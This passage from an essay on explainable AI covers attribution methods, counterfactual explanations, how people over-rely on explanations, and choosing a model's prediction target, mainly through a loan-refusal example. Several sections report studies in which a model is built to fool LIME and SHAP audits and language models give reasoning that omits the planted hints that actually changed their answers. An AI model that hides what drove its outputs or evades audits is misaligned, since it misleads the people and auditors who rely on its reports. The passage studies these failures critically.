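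Even if the calculation is perfect, the applicant cannot tell from it whether 14% is correct. If the model had wrongly given her 30%, the same arithmetic would have divided 24 points just as neatly. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels, which gave it nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart.

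She also can't tell whether form time should count, because it would get the same 3.5 points if it were only a proxy for language.

### What would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations could give counterfactual explanations of their decisions. A program searches for data that are as close as possible to the applicant's but lead to the opposite decision. In the loan case, it looks for the smallest change that brings her score down to 10% or less. Huang and Grote say in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that these explanations are attractive because they take little computation, work with any model, and can be understood by people without training.

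Somebody still has to decide what "close" means. The woman's score might fall to 9% if she had finished the form five minutes sooner, and to 8% if she had two fewer late payments. Both statements are true, but which describes the smaller change depends on how many minutes the designers treat as equivalent to one late payment. The choice becomes much wider with more inputs. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a standard dataset of German loan applicants with 20 inputs.

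A long list of options can help an applicant who plans to apply again, because she can pick the easiest change, but it does less for one who believes the refusal was a mistake. If the lender's file contains three late payments that belong to another customer, a message about finishing the form sooner is true of the model but does not reveal the error. Huang and Grote call counterfactual explanations an inefficient way of detecting mistakes in data. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, so that the applicant could enter her real payment history and see whether she is still refused. The lender would also have to show her the file so that she knew what to correct.

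### Methods that disagree about the same case

The lender could also use LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in the formula are the attribution. The choice between LIME and SHAP would hardly matter if they usually agreed.

Different methods of explaining the same prediction often disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 21 said they had often seen such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including the COMPAS records of 4,937 defendants, with seven inputs each. For a neural network trained on those records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated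 rankings for some defendants, which means that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Agreement was even worse on news articles but much better on photographs, at least between LIME and a version of SHAP, whose rankings had a correlation of about 0.90.

The team also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

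LIME describes how the score behaves near the applicant, while SHAP compares her with a reference group, so both may be right even when their explanations differ. A defender of the methods could argue that this leaves nothing to resolve. Bordt and colleagues agree that the methods measure different things, but they regard this as the problem. An applicant who asks for the reason will receive the answer to one of several technical questions, and mathematics can't determine which question is the right one.

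A single method can also go wrong when inputs are correlated, as loan size and monthly repayment are. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, tested this at the Bank of England using artificial data for which they knew how much each of 50 inputs contributed to the outcome. They trained four types of model, applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the resulting rankings with the true one over 500 runs. When the inputs were independent, the rankings were almost perfect. When the researchers introduced correlations with a median of only about 0.20, median agreement with the true ranking typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In many runs, inputs that were among the three most important dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

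The true ranking describes how the data arose, not how the trained models used them. A model may rely on an input that is only correlated with the true cause. An attribution that reflected this reliance would be faithful to the model but would count as a mistake in the experiment. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure is due to the explanations and how much to the models.

Some of these limits are matters of proof. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when a model is trained on inputs that largely duplicate one another, no ranking of those inputs can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same when the designers retrain it, and put every pair in order. Chance can determine which of two duplicates the model relies on more, so retraining from a different random starting point reverses their order half the time. The top-ranked input changed in 68% of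 77 public datasets. Averaging over many retrained models gives a stable ranking in which the duplicates tie. But the applicant asked about the model the lender used to refuse her, and the average describes the models it might have trained.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a broader result about SHAP and similar methods, whose attributions always add up to the difference between the score and the average. For reasonably flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at showing people how the model behaves. A model with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose the only input is the time spent on the form, and the woman took 20 minutes and scored 14%, against an average of 6%. Form time then receives all 8 points. Two versions of the model could share that average and give her the same 14%, yet one would have given her 12% at 18 minutes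 and the other 16%. The attribution is 8 points in both versions, so she can't use it to work out whether going faster would have helped. Running the model again with 18 minutes entered would show the effect directly.

The theorem shows only that attributions can fail in this way. A lender that wants to rely on an attribution still needs some assurance that its model is not one that produces such failures. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out that theoretical guarantees for explanations of individual decisions exist only for simple decision functions, where people need them least.

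### Explanations from an interested party

A company that builds software to detect skin cancer wants doctors to catch the software's mistakes, so it has good reason to choose the most informative explanation it can find. A lender explaining a refusal has less reason to do this, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. Bordt and colleagues call situations like the lender's adversarial, and argue that post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the decision, are unsuitable there.

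Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how far a dishonest firm could go. They considered an auditor who can submit cases to a model but can't read its code. LIME and SHAP work by submitting artificial cases, and altered or patched-together records often look unlike those of any real person. The researchers built their deception on this difference:

1. They made a biased model that predicted whether defendants were high-risk from race alone.
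2. They made a harmless model that used only an invented input unrelated to race.
3. They trained a detector to tell real records from artificial ones.
4. They combined the three, so that real people went to the biased model and artificial cases went to the harmless one.

On COMPAS records, the invented input replaced race as the most important factor in every LIME explanation tested and in 84% of the SHAP explanations. On the German loan data, where the hidden model decided by gender alone, the disguise worked in 91% of cases with LIME and 85% with SHAP. In the versions built to fool SHAP, the detector sometimes misclassified real people as artificial cases, so the combined model reproduced the biased decisions for only 91% of the defendants and 80% of the loan applicants. A disguise designed for LIME also failed against SHAP, so auditors have an advantage if they keep their choice of method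 secret. Later work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), has looked for defences.

Firms can also rig counterfactual explanations. Many programs find these explanations by starting from the applicant's data and changing it step by step towards a better result. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes models trained so that this search ends far from most people's original data, but much closer if the data are first altered slightly in a prearranged way. A firm can thus make the advice look equally demanding for men and women while giving much easier advice to applicants it favours.

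A lender can get a convenient explanation without cheating. If it would rather not discuss form-filling, it can choose the true statement about late payments. It can also choose the attribution method, its settings, and the group with which the applicant is compared. A regulator could limit this freedom by prescribing all three, but prescribing the model would be harder, and the choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions. In a case where the models agreed, SHAP gave a different explanation for each. A lender with several equally accurate models could therefore keep the one with the least embarrassing explanations.

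Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check little more than whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would often do better to test the decisions themselves. Such testing would expose the deception in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, because a model that decides by race alone produces a large difference between racial groups in its real decisions, whatever appears in the explanations. They also give Rudin's proposal a different basis. If the public is unwilling to trust a lender with any of this discretion, it must forbid complex models, even where they are more accurate, and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

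### Whether an explanation can reveal a wrong decision

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find grounds for a challenge by comparing explanations with common sense. For example, if LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan improved an applicant's chances, something seems to be wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König examine this idea in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They conclude that if the applicant's common sense is correct, the model has made an error somewhere near her case, though not necessarily about her.

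A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have altered a decision, but it doesn't establish whether the decision was justified. Suppose a rejected loan applicant learns that she would have received the loan if she had spent one minute less on the form. She reasons that two people so alike should get the same decision. If she is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but it may be that both should have been refused. Her reasoning also fails when a small difference is a good reason to treat people differently. A lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because the law treats their contracts differently.

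The paper proves similar results for two other combinations. When LIME conflicts with a sound belief about direction, such as the belief that higher income should never hurt, the applicant can conclude only that some nearby estimate is inaccurate, which might not change any decision. When Anchors, which looks for a set of facts sufficient to fix the model's decision, conflicts with her belief about what ought to be sufficient, she can conclude that some nearby decision is wrong. Since most models make errors somewhere, none of these findings obliges a lender to reverse its decision about her.

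*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further, arguing that post-hoc explanations cannot support any genuine challenge because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind an output. This overstates the case, since anyone with access to the model can check whether a counterfactual statement about it is true. If an applicant's file contains another customer's late payments, and the counterfactual shows that the model would approve her without them, she has an excellent challenge. But an odd-looking explanation does not by itself show that a decision was mistaken.

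Freiesleben and his co-authors recommend that the lender's software supply a different output, based on how much equally good models disagree about the same person. Such models can disagree because designers make many arbitrary choices when they train them, such as the random starting point. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models and 30 of them would accept the woman. If her data warrant a refusal, those 30 are wrong, and if her data warrant acceptance, the other 70 are wrong. So a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about what her data warrant. This gives her a better argument than the attribution did, although it doesn't explain her score.

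### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can produce reasons that sound like those of a loan officer. Researchers test whether such reasons are faithful by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues reported tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test they gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and gave reasons for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. Across the biases tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

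Companies have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this has not solved the problem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. This was better than almost never, but in most cases the reasoning still left out the hint that had changed the answer.

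Explanations that a model gives after answering seem no better. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming, for example, that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. The four models tested then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the researchers asked the models to explain their answers, three of them attributed the answer to the added sentence in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which come from different models and from reasoning written before the answer.

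Such an omission would matter a great deal in lending. An employee might have left a note on the woman's file calling her a bad risk, and that note might have moved the model towards refusal. If the written reasons discuss only her debts, she will dispute the debts and never learn about the note.

The lender might instead use a language model to explain another system's decision. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) gave three language models 20 cases in which a software agent had taken a demonstrably wrong action. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The sample is small and at least two of the models are old, but the failures are worrying because checking the facts in the explanations would not have exposed the mistake. The explanations quoted the figures correctly and presented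 the wrong action as, for instance, a cautious approach to costs.

The newest of these studies, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), gave six leading models the task in its title, told them the correct answer at the end, and asked them to explain their reasoning. Only 4 of the 603 explanations attributed an error to the text or the set-up. One model opened by thanking the user in 108 of 114 sessions. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer. Its evidence for this is weaker than that from the experiments with planted causes, because nobody knew what had caused the models' judgements. It does show that apologetic, self-critical explanations can be habitual.

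### Whether a system can owe anyone reasons

A system might be unable to bear a duty to explain its decisions even if its explanations were perfectly faithful. When someone fails in a duty, others can demand amends and penalise them if they refuse. A lender can reopen the woman's file, compensate her and lose its licence, but the model can't do any of this. If engineers retrain it after her complaint, they and the lender are the ones making amends. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reports a common objection to holding AI systems responsible, which is that punishing something incapable of suffering or guilt is meaningless.

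A company can't suffer either, yet courts routinely hold companies liable, so this objection isn't enough by itself. But a company has assets to lose and managers who can change its conduct to keep them. Some scholars have proposed giving AI systems legal personality too. If lawmakers did this for the lender's model and required a fund to pay claims against it, the lender or its customers would have to provide the money, and the lender's managers would still decide how the model worked. The main effect might be to cap the lender's losses.

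Lima and colleagues are more concerned with where people direct their blame. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they understand blame as a response to the reasons on which someone acted. Their argument runs like this:

1. People blame an agent when its reasons fall short of what they are entitled to expect from it.
2. A system that explains its own decisions appears to act on reasons.
3. People will therefore tend to see it as an agent that deserves blame.
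4. Blame directed at the system can obscure the responsibility of the people who developed it.

They add that, as Selbst and Barocas warned, an explanation can shift blame onto the person affected by making her appear to have had control over the result. Designers could exploit both effects to escape responsibility.

Some evidence supports the argument. Studies have found that people blame AI systems for harm, and that they blame a system that makes bail decisions about as much as they blame a human judge. However, people in these studies blamed systems whether or not the systems explained themselves. Lima and colleagues infer that explanations make matters worse, partly from research suggesting that people blame systems more when they see them as more capable and more intentional. That inference is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varies the explanation and measures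 how much people blame the developers.

The philosopher Scott Robbins takes the opposite view. As Lima and colleagues summarise him, explainable systems preserve meaningful human control, so that others can trace responsibility back to designers, users and the people subject to decisions. In the loan case, nobody outside the lender knows that form time affects the score unless the decision is explained. Once a faithful attribution reveals this, the applicant or a journalist could ask who decided to collect that information and whether anyone tested it for bias.

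Both sides could be right about different explanations. A letter stating that "the system considered your application time unusual" encourages the woman to argue with software. A letter stating that the lender uses form time, and naming the department that approved it, tells her whom to hold to account. Lima and colleagues don't reject explanation, but they favour interpretable models, which they think keep attention on the developers. They also favour binding regulation. The program can show that form time added 3.5 points, but no attribution shows who put form time into the model. Robbins's reply therefore depends on the lender disclosing that, as well as on the explanation being faithful.

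## What explanations do to the people who receive them

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. People demand reasons from a system mainly so that someone can catch its errors and the person affected can contest its decision. Whether reasons serve those purposes depends on how readers respond to them, which researchers have to test by experiment.

Explanations reach people in quite different positions. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's advice. She handles many cases, so she may learn where the model tends to go wrong. A refused applicant sees only her own case and has to decide whether to accept the refusal or fight it.

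### How accuracy can rise while users catch fewer errors

Suppose the lender's model recommends yes or no on 100 applications, and the officer makes the final decision. The model is wrong in 20 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, the officer gets a case right whenever she accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. The lender then adds explanations, and she becomes readier to agree:

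| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she accepts (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations she rejects (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 |

The bottom row has improved, but the officer now catches half as many of the model's errors. Over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, has risen from 8 cases to 14, while under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice, has fallen from 20 cases to 8. The officer has not become better at telling good advice from bad. She used to accept 75% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, and she now accepts 90% and 70%, so the gap has shrunk from 35 points to 20.

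If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the explanations are still worth having, since the officer makes 22 mistakes with them instead of 28. They do more harm than good once accepting wrong advice is more than twice as harmful as rejecting right advice. The model's accuracy also matters. If the model were wrong in 40 cases out of 100 and the officer accepted advice at the same rates as before, the explanations would gain her 9 correct decisions and lose her 12.

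The officer would have made 80 correct decisions by following every recommendation without reading anything. Explanations that merely persuade her to agree therefore bring her accuracy closer to the model's and make her less useful as a check on it.

Experimenters can miss these effects if they test only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people more willing to agree with the advice will improve their accuracy.

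### Experiments on people who act on advice

If readable models help people catch errors, the effect should appear with a very simple model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about each flat or eight. They chose flats for which the predictions were almost always the same across conditions, so that any difference in behaviour would come from how they presented the model.

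Participants who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so it was readable in the sense that matters to Selbst and Barocas. On ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model as a black box. To test whether participants would detect errors, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the bathrooms alone added over a million dollars to the price. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. The result was the same in the second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

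The likely reason is that the figures distracted people from the flat. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the formula no longer did harm. In the fourth, with 800 participants, the harm returned but essentially disappeared among those who also saw a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

This is awkward for Rudin's case for readable models, because the flaw was in plain view and people overlooked it. But the participants were laypeople paid a dollar or two to work through a series of flats, and a defendant checking a rule that might send him to jail would surely read it more carefully. Being able to read the formula also helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors, who saw that it would overvalue bathrooms and designed flats to expose this flaw. Readable models may therefore help people looking for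 faults more than people trying to get through a pile of cases.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a problem with earlier studies that seemed to favour explanations. In every study it reviewed for which figures were available, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people assisted by the AI 75%. Participants could therefore have improved simply by deferring to the AI more often.

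In one study, 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews were favourable, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The test questions were chosen so that the AI would be about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was scored 89%, better than either alone. People who were also shown the words that had most influenced the AI scored 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

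The averages hid two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, it raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on that task and learned to distrust it. If so, explanations are least dangerous for users who already know enough to judge the AI's answers without them.

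In a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used written cases and X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. The medical news publication The Hospitalist reports that each clinician saw nine cases, and that 226 received explanations with the AI's advice while 231 did not. The explanation was a heatmap marking the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model.

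Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians without AI were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers also built biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, and that improvement was not statistically significant.

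The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so clinicians had a clue that something was wrong. But a coloured patch over a bone shows only where the information came from. To find the fault, a clinician had to work out that the model was inferring the patient's age from bone density and using age in place of signs of disease. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating, which is a lot to ask of someone making a diagnosis.

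The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they had an AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

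Explanations written by language models may be more persuasive than heatmaps without being more useful. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that such explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. Much of the extra reliance came when the prediction was wrong. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing, but it closely resembles what Bansal and colleagues found with highlighted words. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether the reasoning holds together. That is a serious weakness if language models often leave out what changed their answers, as they did in the experiments with planted hints.

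### Whether better explanations would help

A defender of explanations could reply that these experiments tested bad ones. Nobody should expect a list of coefficients or a coloured X-ray to make a busy person think harder, but a better-designed explanation might.

The message about odd flats is some of the strongest evidence for this reply, because it comes from a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned people to see it. It helped participants resist the model's overestimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. But the message described the flat and gave no reason for the model's prediction. A lender could use the same warning with a model that nobody can read, provided it could detect unusual applications. The warning would not help with errors in cases that look ordinary, such as an 82-year-old patient with breathing trouble.

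*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* offers more direct support from a study of radiology reports. When participants' first judgement and the AI's prediction were both wrong, participants shifted towards the correct answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's mistake. The explanation apparently led them to reconsider their own judgement. Researchers who study trust could easily miss this benefit.

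*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a further encouraging experiment, in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites another, in which highlighting the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning reduced over-reliance, although it also made people agree with the AI more often overall. These two effects are compatible only if people agreed more with right advice and less with wrong advice, which is what an explanation should achieve.

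Bansal and colleagues tried to produce that effect deliberately. Their system explained only its own answer when its confidence was high. When its confidence was lower, it also highlighted the evidence for the alternative. Participants agreed with it less often in the uncertain cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. One difficulty is that uncertain advice can still be right. In each set of reviews, the system classed 25 of its 50 answers as uncertain, and 18 of those 25 were correct. Someone who rejected all 25 would have avoided 7 errors and made 18 new ones. To benefit from the system's uncertainty, participants had to judge the reviews well enough themselves to identify the 7 wrong answers.

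So over-reliance is not inevitable, but no design has proved reliable across tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different kinds of decision may need different kinds of support, and that evaluations should measure whether users recover from errors as well as how confident they feel. A lender could measure recovery before adopting a new explanation by mixing some wrong recommendations with the right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones its officers reject. It could also try having officers assess each application before they see the model's advice, since doing so removed the harm in the third experiment with flats.

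### People who receive an unfavourable decision

A refused applicant cannot overrule the model, so an explanation helps her catch an error only if it leads her to challenge the decision. It might show her what to challenge, but it might also make her think a challenge would be pointless.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, studied how fair people in Britain considered various automated decisions. They invented cases such as refused loans, missed promotions and frozen bank accounts, all of which ended badly for the person concerned. They then wrote four styles of explanation:

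- how much each input had counted for or against the person;
- how far each input would have had to change to alter the result;
- what had happened to a similar person in the past;
- how often people of the same age, sex or income group received each result.

In one case, a 35-year-old driver called Sarah does not qualify for the cheapest car insurance. The insurer tells her about Claire, a previous customer with a similar record, who had an accident the following year.

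Nineteen people discussed the cases in a laboratory, and several objected to judging anyone by statistics about others. One said that Joel's poor performance did not mean Jing would perform badly. Yet the same participant approved of refusing a loan when the explanation told the applicant how he could have got it, such as by earning £2,000 more. The advice made the refusal seem fair, as Selbst and Barocas feared, but gave no reason to think the underlying rule was right.

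In a larger online study, 325 people each saw either one style of explanation repeatedly or no explanation. The style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. When another 65 people compared all four styles for the same person, the differences were significant, and they tended to rate the decision least fair when the explanation described a similar customer. Most applicants receive a single explanation from a single lender, so they are closer to the first group. Binns and colleagues did not test whether people would appeal, and they warn that an explanation could make a decision seem fairer by exploiting cognitive biases.

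UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 British adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. On a seven-point scale, confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

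The researchers see this as a way for courts to strengthen trust. Whether it is good news depends on which appeals people give up. Suppose 100 people lose in court, 20 of them wrongly. Without an explanation, 60 would appeal, including 12 of those who lost wrongly. With an explanation, only 40 would appeal. If everyone who gives up deserved to lose, the courts save time and still hear all 12 wrongly decided cases. If people give up at the same rate whether or not they deserved to lose, the courts hear only 8 of the 12.

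The announcement describes the imagined decision only as unfavourable and does not mention varying whether it was correct. The figures give some reason for concern that explanations may also deter appeals against wrong decisions. Learning in general terms how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 for learning how it had reached its recommendation, but a general description gives a litigant almost no evidence about whether the decision in her case was right. UCD Smurfit School also reports that the sense of being treated with respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can explain a wrong decision as respectfully as a right one.

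Respect has value in itself. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives two separate reasons for letting litigants contest a decision: it corrects errors and it respects their dignity. A considerate explanation may help with dignity while making people less likely to find errors. Organisations that want to avoid appeals therefore have a motive to provide such explanations.

An explanation that equips people to object would probably need different content. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people need to know what a system is for and which norms and values guide its use, as well as how it processes their data. This comes close to Vredenburgh's normative explanation.

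Researchers could test whether explanations help the right people by repeating the Dublin study with one change. Some participants would receive a sound judgment, and others a judgment based on somebody else's criminal conviction. A good explanation would make the first group less likely to appeal and the second group more likely.

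## Justification by designers and the organisations that use the system

The model does not contain the norms and purposes that Kolarova and Schmude want refused applicants to know about, so the people who built it and the people who use it have to supply them. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg compares their work to writing regulations, and finds that they can explain most of it as well as an agency can explain its rules. Even if nobody can follow how a complex model arrives at a score, they can say why it was built to predict one outcome rather than another, why certain facts count as evidence, and what staff should do with the score.

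### What the model predicts

Designers start by choosing a target for the model to predict. To defend it, they have to argue that it is what the decision-maker should care about, or that it tracks this closely enough for everyone the decisions affect. Accuracy tests can't settle this, because they only measure how well the model predicts the chosen target. Designers could support their argument with a note, written before training, of the targets they considered and why they rejected the others. They would also need to compare the chosen target with a more direct measure of what matters.

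American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use software to help pick the patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while doctors considered those of their patients who scored above the 55th. The designers had trained the model to predict each patient's costs as a stand-in for how much care they would need.

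Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients, and cost therefore understates their need. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the researchers compared scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among those the software classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores.

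Of the patients who would receive extra help, 17.7% were Black. NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes how the researchers estimated the share without the bias. They replaced patients just above the threshold with less healthy Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share rose to 46.5%.

Cost had looked like a good proxy by some measures of predictive accuracy, so an ordinary test could easily have revealed no problem. A faithful attribution would also have missed it, because it would only have divided the predicted cost among the inputs, without showing that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

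The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered nearly 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Common healthcare algorithm biased reduces care for black patients*. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the original findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's national figures make it hard to dismiss the problem as local, although they don't cover rival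 products.

Cost might have been a defensible target if the health systems had only wanted to reduce spending. But they wanted to find the patients who most needed help, so the designers had to show that cost reflected need for Black patients as well as white ones. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a question for developers about whether their target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Lenders must also defend their choice of target. "Default" could mean a payment thirty days late or a debt that the lender never recovers, and a borrower who always pays thirty days late but in full would have defaulted only under the first definition.

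### Data, inputs and tests

Designers defending their training data have to show that the people in it resemble the people the lender will score. A lender knows who repaid only among the applicants it accepted, so it has little evidence about the kinds of people it used to turn away. Its records should give the source and dates of the data and identify any groups that are missing or scarce. Strandburg thinks members of the public may be better than the designers at noticing who is missing, because their experience is more varied.

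An input can improve predictions for a bad reason. The bias checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all significant predictors. They have no real bearing on strokes, but they identify patients who use a lot of health care, so the model could work less well for people who seldom see a doctor. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the care programmes to show that the choice of inputs also matters when the target is a biased proxy. An extra input might improve cost predictions because it reveals who has poor access to care, and the ranking by need would then get worse. Designers can defend an input by testing the model with and without it and keeping both sets of results, broken down by group.

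Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, would reject some inputs even if they predict well. A borrower's clothes may indicate income and therefore creditworthiness, but dressing well does not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could borrow a suit. The same reasoning would probably rule out using the time an applicant takes to fill in a form.

Designers also have to defend their choice of tests. A lender can report how often its predictions are right, but applicants have more reason to care how often it refuses people who would have repaid, and whether this happens more to some groups than others. Kusner and Loftus, in an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, compare several measures of fairness. Under demographic parity, a lender would approve the same share of each group. Under equality of opportunity, it would approve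 the same share of those in each group who would repay. A lender could meet the second standard and still refuse many disabled applicants who were unable to repay because employers had discriminated against them. Designers therefore have to say which measure they chose and why. Their defence is more convincing if they recorded the choice before they saw the results, and kept the unfavourable ones.

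### Where refusal begins

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1,000 and a default loses it 9,000. If *p* is the chance of default, a loan earns on average:

(1 − *p*) × 1,000 − *p* × 9,000

The lender's expected profit is zero when *p* = 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000) = 10%. Below that point the lender expects to make money, and above it to lose money. At 14%, the expected profit on the woman's loan is 860 − 1,260 = −400, so the lender does better by refusing her. If a default lost only 4,000, the threshold would rise to 1,000 / 5,000 = 20%, and the expected profit on her loan would be 860 − 560 = 300.

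Her score is the same in both cases, so the refusal depends on the lender's figures. At a 14% default rate, the lender gains by refusing her only if a default loses it more than about 6,140, since 0.86 × 1,000 / 0.14 = 6,143. The lender can defend its loss figure with records of what it recovered from past defaulters and what it spent on collection. Applicants don't have these records. The lender must also show that about 14% of people with her score default. If the true rate were 9%, her loan would earn 910 − 810 = 100 on average, even with the higher loss.

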